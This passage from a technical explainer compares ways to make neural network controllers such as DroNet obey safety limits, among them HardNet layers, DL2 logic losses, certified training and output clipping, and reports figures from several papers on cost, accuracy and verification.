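| Controller | Cost | Largest violation | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 422 | 158 | 0.2 ms |
| Network trained with a penalty for violations | 480 | 6.9 | 0.2 ms |
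| Network with the HardNet layer | 519 | 0 | 2.7 ms |
| Fixed controller, corrected at every step | 948 | 0 | 579 ms |

The built-in limits raised the cost by 23% over the ordinary network and by 8% over the penalty. The method in the last row is the closest to clipping a finished network, because it corrects a controller designed without accounting for the obstacles. Its cost was nearly twice HardNet's, which suggests training with the limits in place can be worthwhile.

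Correct limits can improve accuracy. In another test, Min and Azizan trained networks on 50 points from the middle of a curve and tested them on the whole curve. The mean squared error was 1.85 for an ordinary network and 0.16 for one with the layer. Part of this advantage came from the limits, which contained information about the curve beyond the training points.

For DroNet, training with a continuous limit in place could distort the collision output. When the angle is at its limit, the clipped angle equals d(p), so training can reduce the steering error only by changing p. On car images of sharp bends, it would raise p to permit larger angles, and those images have no collision labels to counteract this. The engineer could treat p as a constant when training the steering, but then an image whose angle exceeds the limit would give no steering gradient, because small changes in s wouldn't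 change the clipped angle.

### Adding the rule to the training loss

Another approach leaves the outputs uncorrected and penalises violations during training. DL2, the system that translates logical rules into losses, has no separate translation for "if C, then L". As *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* explains, it treats this as "not C, or L". Apart from a small extra term for strict inequalities, the loss for the band from 0.1 to 0.2 is then

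max(p − 0.1, 0) · max(0.2 − p, 0) · (max(s − 10, 0) + max(−10 − s, 0))

*DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) proves that its loss is zero exactly when the rule holds. For rules about inputs outside the training set, the method uses PGD to search for inputs that break the rule, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. This made each pass through the data about ten times slower.

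At p = 0.18 and s = 12°, the loss is 0.08 · 0.02 · 2 = 0.0032. Its slope is 0.12 per unit of probability but only 0.0016 per degree of steering. If training could adjust the two outputs directly, gradient descent would push p above 0.2 long before the angle changed noticeably. The rule for this band would then hold with the steering still at 12°. At p = 0.12, the same loss lowers the probability instead, which would speed the drone up, until the stricter rule for the lowest band pushes the probability back up.

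*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) calls this kind of outcome a constraint satisfaction shortcut, in which a network satisfies "if P, then Q" by making P false. *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2024) proposes a different loss to discourage it.

Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, tested such losses on a network whose one continuous output controls a simulated gliding drone. One rule required the output to lie between 0.184 and 0.190 whenever the drone was close to its intended path and at a suitable pitch. After ordinary training, PGD found a violation for every test point. After training with DL2, it found none for 95% of the points, but the typical error rose from 3% to 9% of the output's range. For another rule, which limited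 how quickly the output could change with the input, the figure with DL2 was only 72%, and the error grew fivefold.

Their conditions concerned the drone's state, which is an input. The framework does not allow the network's own outputs in the condition, so a band property would have to be written entirely in the "then" part, as "not C, or L".

The results show a tendency to obey the rule, but PGD can make that tendency look stronger than it is. In a 2026 comparison of several logics, Flinkow and colleagues trained networks to recognise the visible faces of a die. The rule required the output to include exactly one face from each opposite pair, even after small changes to the image. With DL2, PGD found no violation for 90% of the test images, but a verifier proved the rule for only about 3% of the images it checked and disproved it for about 90%. With ordinary training, the verifier proved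 the rule for about 6%. In this test, DL2 seems mainly to have made violations harder for PGD to find.

### Certified training

Certified training replaces the search for violations with a guaranteed bound. If U is an upper bound on the steering angle in a region, the penalty is max(U − limit, 0). Bound propagation computes U from the weights with a formula, so gradient descent can lower U. If the penalties for both steering directions reach zero, the network provably follows the rule throughout that region.

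When bounds are loose, certified training can penalise a network that already satisfies the rule. For the toy network used earlier to explain bound propagation, the multiplier gave an upper bound of 9 degrees, while the true maximum in the band was 6. With a limit of 8 degrees, certified training would change that network's weights even though its output in the band never exceeds the limit.

Accuracy can suffer too. Of the two colour-picture classifiers from the verifier competition, the one trained for larger pixel changes was much less accurate.

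Clipping would not change the toy network's outputs, because they already obey the rule. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) applies output correction to classifiers, with the ACAS Xu aircraft networks as its example.

According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), certified training gives stronger guarantees than differentiable logics but usually supports fewer kinds of property. Over DroNet's whole input box, the bounds would be so loose that the penalty might reach zero only for a network that hardly responds to the image, so small boxes around recorded images are a more realistic target.

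### Clip the network in flight, check it beforehand

Clipping the steering angle guarantees that the rule holds, but the rule then no longer tests the network, because even a network with random weights would satisfy all ten band properties. PGD found violations of all ten in the original DroNet. Clipping would have hidden these inconsistencies between the two outputs without removing their cause.

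Clipping is most useful when the limit has to hold in every scene and the nearest permitted value is always acceptable, as with an angle beyond which a fast drone loses control. Clipping is a poor choice when flying nearly straight may be more dangerous than turning, for example when there is an undetected wall ahead.

Checking the unclipped network is more useful when an engineer is choosing between networks or deciding whether to collect images with both labels. Clipping also can't enforce some properties. A local property might compare the steering angle with the angle for an original photograph, which isn't available in flight. A two-input property likewise needs a second image that isn't available.

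An engineer can build in the limit and still check it, and can also record the angle before and after clipping on real flights. Suppose clipping changes the angle on 300 of 10,000 images. If most of the 300 show sharp bends, the limit is probably too strict. If most show straight, empty roads, the steering output is probably wrong, and more training is a better fix than changing the limit. Frequent clipping can also serve as a warning during flight, and unlike a monitor on the network's neurons, it doesn't need recorded ranges.
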